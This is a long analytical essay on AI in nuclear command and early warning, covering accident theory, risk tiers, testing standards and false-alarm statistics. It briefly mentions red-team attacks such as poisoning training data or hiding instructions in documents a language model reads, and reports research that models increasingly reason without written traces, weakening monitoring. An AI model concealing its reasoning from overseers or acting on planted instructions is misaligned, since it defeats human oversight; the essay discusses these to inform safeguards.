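Another argument comes from the study of industrial disasters. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will occasionally have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, so their parts affect one another in ways nobody anticipated. They are also tightly coupled, so one step follows another too quickly, and with too little slack, for operators to stop a fault from spreading. Small failures that would be harmless separately can then combine into a disaster.

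Safeguards are also parts of the system, so each one adds new ways for it to fail. The political scientist Scott Sagan gave an example in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), which applied Perrow's theory to nuclear weapons. In January 1968 an American B-52 bomber was circling near the base at Thule in Greenland, where a radar scanned for Soviet missiles. If the base went silent, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it or its communications had merely failed. The bomber, which was carrying four hydrogen bombs, caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base. None of the bombs produced a nuclear explosion, but if one had, it could have destroyed the base when there was no longer a crew overhead to report what had happened. Commanders in the United States might have taken the silence for the start of a Soviet attack.

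An AI safeguard could create a similar problem. A program that compares satellite and radar reports to screen out false alarms might catch many of them. But dual phenomenology relies on the two sensors being independent, and both sets of data would now pass through one program. A flaw in that program, or tampering by an opponent, could make a false attack look confirmed or hide a real one. Officers who trust the screening may also examine the raw data less carefully.

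AI may also tighten the coupling. Kimball quotes a 2021 report by the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which described data passing from a sensor "through a series of humans" to a weapon. The commission expected AI to automate some of those steps and make the chain more like a web. It was describing a gain in military efficiency, but in Perrow's terms the change adds connections and removes the people who could have stopped an error from passing to the next step.

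A government can't use Perrow's theory to estimate how likely an accident is. Other researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control found organisations that ran dangerous, tightly coupled systems for years with few accidents. But those organisations do their real work every day and see the results, while no warning crew has ever handled a real nuclear attack.

The theory also applies to any other new equipment, such as a radio. To single out AI, critics need a further reason to think it will behave less predictably than other components. Shanahan's reason is that several AI models working together may produce results that nobody programmed or expected. He considers software agents especially hard to restrict, because it is easier to give an agent a task than to enforce a list of things it must not do.

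### Deliberate friction

Some of the delay in nuclear command is intentional, such as the delay added by electronic locks on weapons. Delay gives contrary evidence time to arrive, and each extra person in the chain can refuse to pass on a report that looks wrong.

Opponents of using AI in these roles usually cite Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in September 1983 judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* describes Petrov as acting more on instinct than on formal protocol, and says it is "anyone's guess" whether an AI system would have reached the same conclusion. A summary of the Vatican meeting's declaration in Vision IAS's *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026) also lists the loss of human hesitation among the dangers.

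The value of friction depends on how much time leaders have. Shanahan notes that they may have days or weeks to deliberate in some crises and only minutes in others. In a slow crisis, friction does little harm. General Cotton wants to save hours in preparing a new strike option, but during those hours planners might notice that the option is a bad one.

After a warning of a missile attack, however, a slower system could leave the president to decide on less evidence. Kimball proposes that nuclear-armed states move away from plans for prompt retaliation, which would remove the deadline. The case for friction in early warning therefore depends largely on a change in nuclear policy that STRATCOM has not accepted. Without that change, adding friction lowers one risk but raises the risk that the president will have less evidence when deciding.

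### People and old systems fail too

Supporters of AI reply that critics compare it with an idealised version of the human system. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American fighter jet. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that American forces had misidentified the jet as an anti-ship missile, and that an officer with the carrier group then did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. The Washington Times (2025) quotes the investigators' finding that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that the decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent".

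An American missile strike on an Iranian school in February 2026, which killed an estimated 120 children, is a harder case for defenders of friction. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports secondhand that investigators blamed a missed note from an intelligence analyst and computer systems that didn't communicate with each other. The US military was using AI widely to select targets in that war, but the former officials and other sources cited in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) blamed people. A gap between systems might stop an error from spreading in other cases, but here it blocked a correction.

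Shanahan accepts that humans will always be fallible but denies that AI is therefore always the answer. The critics' best response is that the existing system's failures are at least familiar. Officers know that sunlight on clouds can resemble a launch and that tired crews make mistakes, and they have developed procedures to deal with both. A new AI system would fail in ways they haven't yet learned to recognise. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) notes that peacetime data differ from crisis data, so testing may not reveal those failures.

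This response is a good argument for requiring AI to prove itself before anyone relies on it, but a weaker one for excluding it permanently. Every known failure surprised somebody the first time, and experience would make AI's failures familiar too. The people in the present system haven't faced a real nuclear attack either.

### How much to exclude

None of these critics asks for a ban on all AI in nuclear operations. Shanahan thinks today's language models are too unreliable for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions, but he expects AI to be very useful in designing warheads and keeping weapons safe and secure. For most uses between these extremes, he wants detailed studies first, and prohibitions where they show the combined risks are too great.

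Kimball would go further and keep AI out of choosing nuclear targets, both in prepared war plans and during a war. But he would accept it in early warning if it remained physically disconnected from launch authority. The Vatican meeting's declaration is vaguer. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) reports that it seeks a treaty against "reckless integration" of AI in nuclear weapons operations, a phrase that could cover many uses or very few. Slovic and Lin emphasise institutions that would restrain leaders from acting on their worst impulses, even when AI adds to the pressure.

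Some of these remedies don't fit the central argument very well. Physical disconnection prevents a faulty warning program from firing a missile, but a president could still order a launch because of its false warning. A ban on AI inside NC3 would have a similar gap. Shanahan considers it almost certain that AI will enter the neighbouring systems, and Kimball quotes Admiral Correll telling Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to STRATCOM's mission. If errors mostly come from conventional intelligence, they will reach the briefing whether or not the nuclear network contains AI. Disclosing AI's part in an assessment, checking the original data independently and allowing more time to decide would address that problem more directly.

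## The case for deciding use by use

Shanahan's request for separate studies of most uses leads to a third position, that each use should be decided separately rather than all adopted or all rejected. A program that predicts when a radio needs a new part has little in common with one that advises a president during a crisis, so approving one gives no reason to approve the other.

Paul Scharre and Michael Depp of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, took this view in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (War on the Rocks, 2024). They thought AI could reduce the risk of a surprise attack, but that a "dead hand" would be dangerous. They also worried that without clear policy guidance, the military might reject useful tools or adopt harmful ones.

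There may still be time to write that guidance. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judged that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although work on AI for NC3 cybersecurity continued. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a February 2025 workshop where specialists noted that much of the American NC3 system was too old to run AI.

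### Lin's principles

The most detailed method for judging individual uses comes from Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a 2025 article in the Texas National Security Review. Lin, who is also Slovic's co-author, thinks it absurd to let AI decide on a launch and harmless to let a word processor finish an officer's sentence. Most serious proposals fall between these extremes, and Lin offers five principles for them:

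- Humans remain the most important part of nuclear command. A chain automated all the way from the sensors to a confident recommendation would leave the leader with nothing else to go on.
- The risk of an AI tool depends on the country's nuclear posture, meaning its weapons, plans and command arrangements.
- Countries are unlikely to agree on limits, because they could not verify what software the others run.
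- A country can reduce the risks from its own AI by choosing its uses carefully.
- In some roles, AI can strengthen human control.

The risk from warning software depends partly on a country's nuclear posture. A false warning is most dangerous to a country that might fire its silo-based missiles before an attack could destroy them. If the United States gave up those missiles, which Lin neither recommends nor opposes, the same software would carry less risk. A risk rating written for the United States may therefore not suit a country that relies on submarines.

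Lin's example of AI strengthening control concerns the people who handle nuclear weapons. The Pentagon continuously checks them for problems such as debt, drug misuse and security violations. AI could sort the information from these checks and flag cases for human review, or help recognise authorised staff by the way they walk. Both uses would support the "never" half of the always/never rule, though a recognition system that locked out a loyal crew in wartime would weaken the "always" half.

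For choosing among uses, Lin gives six conditions that make one less risky:

- mistakes would do little harm;
- companies already do something similar;
- people have time to review the output;
- there is a clear fact to check the output against;
- the rest of the system can work without the AI;
- something independent of the AI can limit the damage if it fails.

The more of these criteria a use meets, the stronger the case for it. But Lin says they don't share a common scale, so a simple count could mislead. Catastrophic stakes can outweigh several criteria that favour a use. For example, an AI system for launching missiles would be less risky if someone could disable a missile fired by accident, but Lin isn't suggesting that anybody should build such a system.

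### Comparing the functions

Hays sorts uses of AI into three tiers. High-risk uses could have catastrophic or irreversible strategic consequences. Medium-risk uses could impair decisions, increase errors or cause instability, while low-risk uses mainly support other work. An earlier study, *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Hruby and Miller, 2021), examined possible gains and dangers function by function. The table lists Hays's tiers beside gains and failures drawn from these works and Lin's, and applies Lin's condition about review time to each function.

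| Function | Possible gain | Worst failure | Can a human check the output in time? | Hays's tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive maintenance | Staff replace parts before they break | Equipment and its backup fail together | Usually, over days or weeks | Low |
| Message routing (routine traffic) | Messages get through a damaged network | Rerouting cuts off a key decision-maker | Rarely before the message moves, though logs allow a later check | Medium |
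| Sensor fusion | A faster and fuller picture of a possible attack | A false attack looks confirmed, or a real one goes unseen | Only partly, within minutes | None of its own |
| Ranking warnings | Operators see urgent reports sooner | The software buries the report that matters | On a quiet day, yes; during an attack, only the top few | Medium |
| Strike planning | Planners can compare more options | The software misreads intent and sets the wrong priorities | Before a crisis, yes; during one, hardly | Medium, or high if leaders act on a plan without senior review |
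| Crisis advice | Leaders notice options they had missed | Leaders follow bad advice and escalate | Rarely, because time is short and nobody knows the right answer | High, if leaders treat the advice as authoritative under time pressure |

Hays rates routine monitoring of warning sensors as low risk, but automated threat assessment by opaque models as high risk. Sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one picture, could be close to either, depending on whether the software only aligns the data or also reports an attack. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists workshop counted early warning among the low-stakes uses when the software follows hand-written rules, but became more worried when they considered generative AI.

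Specialists also disagree about decision support. Hruby and Miller called it relatively low risk, while Hays puts crisis advice in the top tier. They disagree partly because they define the term differently. Hruby and Miller included tools as simple as a display of possible courses of action, whereas Hays meant recommendations that leaders follow because they have no time to question them. A government that approved "decision support" as a category would therefore approve both. Even a tool that only supplies information can do harm. Slovic and Lin warn that AI could give leaders more information than they can handle during a crisis.

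### An easy case: predictive maintenance

Suppose software monitors a generator at a remote communications site and predicts that its fuel pump will fail within a month. Companies already use similar software. If the prediction is wrong, the crew wastes a pump and an afternoon. The crew has weeks to review the prediction, and a mechanic can take out the pump and measure the wear, which provides the clear fact Lin asks for. If the software breaks down, the crew can return to replacing pumps on a fixed schedule, and a backup generator limits the damage if a pump fails unexpectedly.

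This use meets all six of Lin's conditions, but only while the old safeguards remain. If managers saved money by ending scheduled inspections, a fault that the software missed would go unnoticed. The same program might also monitor the backup generator, which probably has the same kind of pump, and miss the same fault in both. A spy who obtained its records would learn which sites were out of order. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* similarly says that software that models ageing warheads carries less operational risk than warning software, but could leak technical secrets if badly secured.

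Even a low-risk use should therefore have conditions. Keeping the inspections, checking the backup separately and protecting the data would be enough to justify this one, and none of these steps is difficult.

### A contested case: ranking warnings for a command centre

Command centres receive more reports than their staff can read closely, so software that puts the urgent ones first is attractive. But Hays worries that such triage would change how leaders see a conflict and so bias their decisions.

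If 200 reports arrive in ten minutes and the crew can examine only 20 of them properly, picking at random gives the most important report a 10% chance of being examined. Software that places that report in the top 20 in 95% of tests does much better, but those tests would have used exercises and ordinary days. If a real attack looked so different that the figure fell to 5%, the crew would do worse than by picking at random, and nothing on the screen would show it.

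Lin's conditions give a mixed result here. The stakes are very high, although companies use software to rank cybersecurity alerts. Crews have time to review the ranking on a quiet day, but in Blair's timeline they have about three minutes after the first satellite data to report their confidence. They can check the software's rankings of test launches and satellite launches against what happened, but they have no large nuclear attack to check against. The centre could work without the software as long as the crew kept practising. Radar can limit the damage from a bad ranking, but its evidence arrives later.

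Ranking warning reports doesn't help when the reports themselves are false. In November 1979, somebody caused a false alarm by loading a training tape into a working American warning computer, which then showed a realistic attack. Lin argues that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have taken the attack for a real one, because a good training tape contains everything the sensors would report. Ranking software would have put those reports at the top, and a person had to look beyond the sensor data to discover the mistake.

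The wording of each report also matters. War on the Rocks gives the example of an algorithm trained to recognise a missile being fuelled. An analyst who sees the label "fueling" may look for more evidence, whereas the label "preparing to launch" adds a conclusion that may be wrong.

The software should probably rank only routine reports, with missile detections always going directly to the crew. The crew could also spend a few of its 20 checks on reports chosen at random from the bottom of the list. This would take a little attention but might show, over months of ordinary work, whether the software was ranking important reports too low. Hays's medium rating seems about right if both measures are in place, but without them the software would become high-risk as soon as an attack began.

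### What testing would have to show

*Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, divides the oversight of AI into auditing a model before use, monitoring it in operation and investigating incidents afterwards. In nuclear warning, an investigation could come too late to matter, so oversight has to rely more on auditing and monitoring.

American officials had no agreed standard for this in early 2025, as far as participants in a Federation of American Scientists workshop knew. The Federation's memo proposes that STRATCOM, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, two Pentagon policy offices and the agency that oversees the weapons laboratories jointly write one. STRATCOM and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would then apply it. This would combine knowledge of nuclear operations and of AI, but STRATCOM would be helping to judge whether tools it wants are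 good enough.

*An independent audit* would help with that problem. Hays wants outside checks in peacetime and in crisis procedures, and says proprietary software and excessive secrecy are obstacles. In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called for every nuclear-armed country to carry out fail-safe reviews that take account of AI. These are independent, periodic reviews of how to prevent accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The article warns that three assumptions behind earlier reviews may no longer hold: that systems mostly behave as designed, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can test a technology adequately. A good audit team would need experts in both advanced AI and nuclear operations because, according to the article, the people who build advanced AI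 generally don't understand nuclear operations and many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI.

*Red-teaming* means having a friendly team attack the system as an enemy would. The Federation's memo calls for the team to try a range of known attacks on AI, and to watch the operators as well as the software. An enemy might corrupt the training data or hide instructions in a document that a language model will read. Hruby and Miller note that corrupted training data can be hard to detect until the system makes a mistake. Scharre and Depp asked whether the United States should require two independent AI systems, trained on different data with different algorithms, much as dual phenomenology requires two kinds of sensor. This would make it harder for one trick to fool both, but would not help if both received the same false sensor data.

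*Behaviour on unfamiliar inputs* is harder to test, and Hruby and Miller warn that machine learning can fail suddenly on them. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* points out that nobody has data from fighting a nuclear war. Engineers therefore have to simulate the missing cases, and their simulations rely on guesses about how an enemy would attack. One useful test is to leave a whole type of missile or weather out of the training data and then present it to the system, which should report that its output is uncertain.

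*Fallback* covers what happens when the AI is removed. Hays wants systems that lose performance gradually, so that one failure doesn't bring down the rest. Workshop participants feared that people would lose skills as they relied more on machines. An examiner could switch off the AI without notice during an exercise and compare the crew with one that had never used it. If the crew that normally used the AI did much worse, the centre would no longer have a real fallback.

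All these tests should include the people who will use the system. The Federation's memo recommends testing with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, since automation bias may appear only then. The workshop recommended comparing AI with other ways of getting the same benefit. For example, a change in doctrine might give a president more time to decide with less risk than AI would.

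### Why explanation is hard

Hays wants commanders and civilian leaders to understand why a system gave a particular assessment. Machine learning makes this difficult because, as Lin notes, people generally can't translate a model's internal numbers into rules they understand. The model may also rely on a correlation unrelated to the cause. For example, a program might learn to recognise missile launches from a feature that happened to be common in the training images, and then miss a launch that lacks it.

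Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Reviewers can read this text for mistakes or unwanted plans, which seems to offer a solution. The text contributes to a system's monitorability, which the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how far people can tell from an AI's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

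But this evidence is becoming less useful. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make AI monitorable are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than expected. One reason is that models can now solve harder problems without writing anything down. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did this with mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models that the institute tested had managed only problems that would take about six minutes.

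These tests involved general-purpose models and mathematics, not nuclear warning. They matter most for language models that might summarise intelligence or advise in a crisis. If such a model can reach a conclusion without writing out its reasoning, the reasoning it does show may leave out what decided the answer. A small program that classifies heat signatures usually writes no reasoning, so the trend makes little difference to it.

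A use of AI needs more explanation when people cannot check the output in another way. If software flags a pump as faulty, a mechanic can examine the pump without knowing why it was flagged. A leader advised that an opponent would back down has no such check and can judge the advice only by its reasoning. Current models are least able to give reliable explanations for uses like this, which need them most.

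### Objections from both sides

People who want to keep AI out of nuclear decisions fear that low-risk uses will turn into high-risk ones. Scharre and Depp call this "creeping automation". A command might introduce ranking software as an optional aid, then cut the staff who read the full list, and later let the software's top item go straight into the president's briefing. Each change would look small, and the software would keep its original risk rating. Years without an attack could also increase the misplaced trust that Horowitz describes, without providing any evidence of how the software would perform in one.

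A sensible reply is to make each approval expire, and to require a new review whenever the model, its data, its users or its role changes. Periodic fail-safe reviews could do this. In a crisis, however, commanders might use a tool beyond its approved role before any reviewer knew about it. Technical limits, such as not connecting the ranking software to the system that prepares briefings, would then be more reliable than written ones.

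Judging uses one at a time can also miss how they combine. The Nuclear Threat Initiative says that AI interacts across nuclear systems and does not behave like a separate piece of hardware. Some of the danger lies outside nuclear command. Lin imagines an AI with authority to make non-nuclear attacks on satellites that guide conventional weapons. If the same satellites also served nuclear forces, their owner might see the attack as a threat to its deterrent. A review limited to NC3 would not cover that AI. This is a serious weakness in the use-by-use approach, so somebody has to review the uses together as well as individually.

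People who want faster adoption object that the tests could amount to a ban. If a system passes a number of independent tests without a failure, statisticians can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about three divided by the number of tests. To show that it fails less than once in 1,000 attacks, testers would need to run about 3,000 realistic simulated attacks without a failure. A demand for full explanations would exclude most modern models. Hruby and Miller wrote in 2021 that AI for early warning should be understandable and continuously tested, and that neither such systems nor the protocols for testing them existed yet.

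The existing system could not pass such a test either. A fairer standard would be whether the crew does better with the AI than without it, including on bad days and when the AI fails. Maintenance software could meet that standard soon, and perhaps so could software that ranks routine reports. For advice about how to respond to a nuclear attack, the standard may well rule out using AI for now, which is reasonable when nobody can show that the advice is any good. Scharre and Depp also expect clear standards to speed up adoption, because developers would know what they had to prove.

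## Does AI make attack warning more reliable?

Testers can compare how well warning crews do with and without AI by counting false alarms, which report attacks that aren't happening, and missed attacks, which are real but go unreported. According to *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a paper on the dangers of automating nuclear systems, AI might reduce both, partly because it can process large amounts of data quickly. But any program can reduce one kind of mistake by allowing more of the other, so AI makes warning more reliable only if it reduces one without increasing the other.

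### From a hot dot to a warning

Many warning satellites orbit about 36,000 kilometres up, and from there a missile fills less than one pixel of an infrared image, too little to show its shape. Software has to recognise it by its brightness, its movement, and how the brightness changes as engines burn and stages drop away. *Plume recognition* uses a machine-learning program that learns these patterns from labelled recordings.

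*Clutter rejection* means discarding things other than missiles that look like hot dots, such as fires, sunlit cloud edges and electronic noise. Older filters do this well when the missile is bright, but they tend to miss dim missiles and produce many false alarms. This is the main reason researchers have turned to neural networks.

The software must then join the dots from successive images into a path, a step called *track association*. If it joins flickers from several clouds, it creates a false track, the path of a missile that doesn't exist. A machine-learning model can score how plausible each join is. Agahi describes software from the defence company Northrop Grumman that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile.

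The next step is *fusion* with radar tracks and other intelligence, where Saltini and colleagues expect AI to cut false alarms and confirm real threats sooner. *Anomaly detection* monitors the equipment itself. A program learns what normal sensor readings look like and flags departures from them, so operators can suspect a broken sensor before they suspect an attack.

A fusion program processes data from all the sensors, whereas a program that recognises plumes or rejects clutter can work on one sensor's data without touching data from the others.

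### What the published tests found

The closest public test to the real task comes from Stumpp, Byrne and George (2023), in *Point-Source Target Detection and Localization in Single-Frame Infrared Imagery*. No real missile-warning images were publicly available, so they used an Air Force simulator to produce views from a high orbit, each with one target. They trained ten neural networks on these images. Nine learned the task and found between 82% and 84% of the targets, with false detections ranging from about one in every 50 images to one in every six.

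The networks found nearly every target whose signal was more than ten times as strong as the surrounding clutter and noise. Below five times, the detection rate fell rapidly towards zero. These results don't mean that AI would miss a sixth of all long-range missiles, because the researchers deliberately chose difficult targets and a real system would have several minutes of images instead of one. The results are more informative about the trade-off between missed targets and false detections. The most sensitive network found two more targets in every hundred than one of the less sensitive networks, but it produced more than four times as many false detections, an increase that Stumpp and colleagues called unacceptable.

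The best false-alarm rate was one false detection per 50 test images, but those images were only 128 pixels on each side. At that rate, a hypothetical sensor image of 4,096 pixels on each side, which has the area of 1,024 test images, would contain about 20 false detections. Track association, a later step, would have to discard almost all of them.

Performance can also drop when the images change. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Representations for Cross-Domain Infrared Small Target Detection*, trained detectors on one collection of infrared images and tested them on others. DNANet, which Stumpp and colleagues also tried, found 95% of the targets in one unfamiliar collection. In another it found only 73%, with a false-alarm rate more than four times as high. Some of that gap may reflect harder images, but testing only on the first of these collections would have given no reason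 to expect the second result. Fu and colleagues designed a network to reduce the problem, so it may be partly solvable.

After detecting a launch, officers need to know what kind it is. Dichter, in *Machine Learning for Launch Assessment*, built a classifier from the altitude and speed shown in 122 public launch webcasts. It compares a new launch with every earlier one, allowing for engines that fire at slightly different times, and assigns it the label of the closest matches. It was wrong about 12% of the time overall, but did much better at the distinction most important for warning, between a rocket heading for orbit and one that will come back down. It recognised 98% of the cases in which the rocket would come down after a single observation, and all of them after 20 seconds. However, only nine of the 122 launches were of this kind, and they were civilian flights. Dichter also found that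 errors were more likely when the database held no similar launch, as could happen with a new missile.

The most encouraging result comes from wildfire detection, which also involves finding heat from orbit. Vanunu, Nadler and Karnieli (2026), in *Comparing a gradient boosting algorithm to the GOES FDC for wildfire detection*, trained a model on images from American weather satellites and compared it with the fire-detection software already in use. The model was more accurate in all five regions tested and gave fewer false alarms. Of 51 past fires, it was first to detect 26, ahead of the existing software and a second satellite instrument. The existing software was first for six. At night the model remained accurate, while the existing software found about 3% of the fires.

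So machine learning can reduce both kinds of error at once, at least for fires. But Vanunu and colleagues had more than 300,000 confirmed fire detections from that second instrument to train on, and military researchers have no comparable data for attacks.

The wider field has made less progress than its size suggests. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (Bouwmans, Zakharova and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 1,000 papers and concluded that no algorithm can yet deal with all the main difficulties together. One reason it gives is the lack of a single large, realistic and accurately labelled dataset. Secret military systems may well be better, but outsiders cannot check this.

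### What the Space Force is doing

The US Space Force is replacing much of its warning system. Albon (2026) reports in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* that the service retired the last two Defense Support Program satellites in September 2026, more than 50 years after the first went up. On the ground, it is introducing FORGE, software that processes infrared data from current and future satellites. Space Operations Command says a warning squadron in Colorado accepted a major part of FORGE on 23 September 2025. Space Systems Command, which buys the service's equipment, quotes an officer saying FORGE brings "more accuracy", but its announcement gives no figures and doesn't mention AI.

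Northrop's program for removing false tracks more clearly uses machine learning. C4ISRNET, a military technology publication, reported that the company planned to deliver it in early 2025 for the satellites that now do most of the infrared warning. Space Force staff were then tracking thousands of potential missile incidents a month. In November 2026, Agahi still qualified the program's benefits with "if successful".

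The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) wants to go further and use AI to combine satellite images, radar and classified reports on space and missile threats. Its *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a request to companies with a deadline in September 2026, requires the tool to display new data within five seconds, and preferably two, attach a confidence score to its outputs and show where the data came from. These sensible requirements address some of the critics' worries that uncertainty gets left out of briefings. But the alerts are meant to suit fully automated work as well as work with an analyst in charge, so how much checking a person does would depend on who adopted the tool. The request also isn't specific to nuclear warning.

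None of these programmes has published results that show whether AI has made American attack warning more reliable.

### Would AI have caught the famous false alarms?

Lin thinks an AI combining all the sensor data would have mistaken the November 1979 training tape for a real attack. That is right if the AI received its data after the tape had entered the system. A program at each radar or satellite station, reading only that station's signals, would have detected no attack. Officers resolved the alarm in much the same way, by checking with the stations directly.

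In June 1980, a faulty chip in a communications device at NORAD put the digit 2 into messages that should have reported zero missiles. Screens at other command posts showed 2 incoming missiles, then 200, and the totals changed erratically and differed between posts. Anomaly detection would very probably have caught the error, because no real attack behaves that way. An ordinary error check on the messages would also have caught it, at much lower cost and without machine learning.

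In September 1983, the Soviet Union's new warning satellites mistakenly reported five American missiles. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (2019) calls this the most famous near-accident involving automation. The cause was sunlight reflecting off high clouds, which had lined up with a satellite's view of an American missile field. A model trained on many such reflections might well have rejected this one. But the satellites were new and the alignment was rare, so their recordings might have contained no examples. A model trained without any could have repeated the mistake, possibly with high confidence.

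Petrov, the officer on duty, later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles. Agahi doubts that software good at detecting launches would have the political and military context to make this strategic judgement. Engineers could add a rule that small attacks are unlikely, but that would make the software less likely to recognise a real attack that began with a few missiles aimed at the leadership.

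In both American false alarms, the satellites and radars worked properly, and the error entered where their data were combined. An AI program that fuses sensor data would sit at that same point. Having two kinds of sensor did not keep the false attack off the screens. It helped only because people could check each source separately.

### What an alarm is worth

A calculation with illustrative inputs shows why this independence is so valuable. Suppose that 1 alert window in 100,000 contains a real attack, and that a sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of the windows without one. Each alarm counts as a single event. If a window lasted a day, there would be one attack in about 274 years and a false alarm roughly every three years.

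Over 100,000 windows, the sensor would give about 0.99 correct alarms on average and about 100 false ones, so the chance that any particular alarm is real is 0.99 divided by 100.99, or about 1%. In general, if *p* is the chance of an attack, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is real is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). Because *p* is tiny, even an excellent sensor gives more false alarms than real ones.

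The table shows the same calculation for other arrangements. In the rows with two sensors, an alarm counts only if both sensors give it.

| Arrangement | Correct alarms per 100,000 windows | False alarms per 100,000 windows | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.99 | 100 | About 1% |
| One sensor, with a tenth of the false alarms | 0.99 | 10 | About 9% |
| Two independent sensors | 0.98 | 0.1 | About 91% |
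| Two sensors read by one model, which repeats 10% of false alarms | 0.98 | 10 | About 9% |
| The same shared model, with a tenth of the false alarms in each feed | 0.98 | 1 | About 50% |
| Two independent sensors, each with its own model and a tenth of the false alarms | 0.98 | 0.001 | About 99.9% |

Adding a second, independent sensor helps much more than improving one sensor tenfold, because both sensors would have to make separate, rare mistakes in the same window to produce a false warning. If both feeds pass through one model, and a false alarm in one has a 10% chance of appearing in the other, nearly all of that benefit disappears. To get back to 91%, the shared model would have to cut each feed's false alarms a hundredfold.

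The 10% figure is invented, and nobody has published a real one. But even if the model repeated only 1 false alarm in 100, a double alarm would be about as likely to be false as real.

To preserve dual phenomenology, AI should be used within each sensor's own processing, and the channels should stay separate until a person compares them. Using a separate model for each sensor could improve an already good rule, as the last row shows. A fusion program could still help officers understand the size and direction of an attack, but its agreement with the sensors shouldn't count as confirmation, because its output is based on their data. DIU's demand that software show the origin of its data would help if officers could see at a glance that two reports had come through the same model.

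The calculation also matters for deciding when to call the president. On Blair's timeline, the conference can start before radar has detected anything. With these figures, the advisers would join the call over an alarm with a 1% chance of being real, and the alarm would become credible only when radar also detected an attack.

A large attack would produce hundreds of detections over several minutes, which is much stronger evidence than a single alarm. The chance of an attack rises in a crisis. If it were 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, a single sensor's alarm would have about a 50% chance of being real. Officers would be right to take the alarm more seriously, but if they had overestimated the danger of war, they would also overestimate the chance that the alarm was real.

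### Nothing to learn an attack from

Warning crews see many launches, including missile tests, space launches and missiles fired in regional wars. The retired satellites, for example, detected Iraqi missiles in 1991. A model can learn from these what a single launch looks like, but it can't learn what a large nuclear attack looks like because there has never been one.

An attack would differ from a series of single launches. Dozens of missiles might rise from one field within a minute, close enough for their images to merge into one bright patch. Bouwmans and colleagues treat separating such overlapping spots as a different problem from ordinary detection, with its own methods, and DIU says existing tools struggle with closely spaced objects. Each image in Stumpp and colleagues' test contained exactly one target. A real attacker might also destroy satellites or try to deceive the sensors.

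Simulation can make up for the shortage of training data. Stumpp and colleagues generated 700,000 images, of which 420,000 were usable. It is harder to establish whether the images resemble an attack, since there is nothing to compare them with. Simulation also creates a risk for dual phenomenology. If two teams build separate models for satellite and radar but train both on simulated attacks from the same simulator, the models may share its mistakes. Their errors would then be correlated even though no data passed between them.

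New equipment can also make a warning model less reliable. A model trained on recordings from old satellites may perform differently on data from their replacements, much as DNANet's performance changed from one image collection to another. New types of missile can cause errors too. A hypersonic glide vehicle is launched on a rocket, so a satellite should detect the launch, but the vehicle then manoeuvres instead of following a predictable arc. Software trained only on ordinary ballistic missiles might report the launch correctly but predict the wrong target.

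### The attack nobody reports

A program that removes false tracks can also remove a real one, though most of the debate is about false alarms. *Out of the Loop Again* notes that a missed attack may make a first strike more likely to succeed. Operators would also have trouble learning from such mistakes because a deleted track, unlike a false alarm, doesn't appear on the screen.

Suppose that AI cuts a sensor's false alarms tenfold but lowers its detection rate from 99% to 90%. The chance that any one alarm is real would be about 8%, almost the same as if detection had stayed at 99%, so someone who checked only how often alarms were right would hardly notice the drop in detection. Yet two such sensors would both detect the same attack only 81% of the time, compared with 98% before. If one model processed both feeds and had not been trained to recognise a particular missile, both sensors might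 miss it.

Whether a missed attack or a false alarm is worse depends on the country. The United States could still retaliate from submarines after a missed attack, while a false alarm could lead it to start a nuclear war, so it has good reason to tolerate some risk of missing an attack to avoid a false alarm. A country that keeps a few missiles in known places might make the opposite choice. In either case, the software could label doubtful tracks instead of deleting them. Crews would have more to look at, but they could still find a real missile that the software had mislabelled.

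### Evidence that would settle the question

The most useful evidence would come from running AI alongside the warning crew. The software would receive live data from the satellites and radars, but its results would go to a sealed record that the crew could not see. Testers would later compare that record with the crew's for each launch. The Space Force has done something similar, though it did not claim to be testing AI. According to SpaceWar, it tested an earlier part of FORGE on real events alongside the older system before accepting it.

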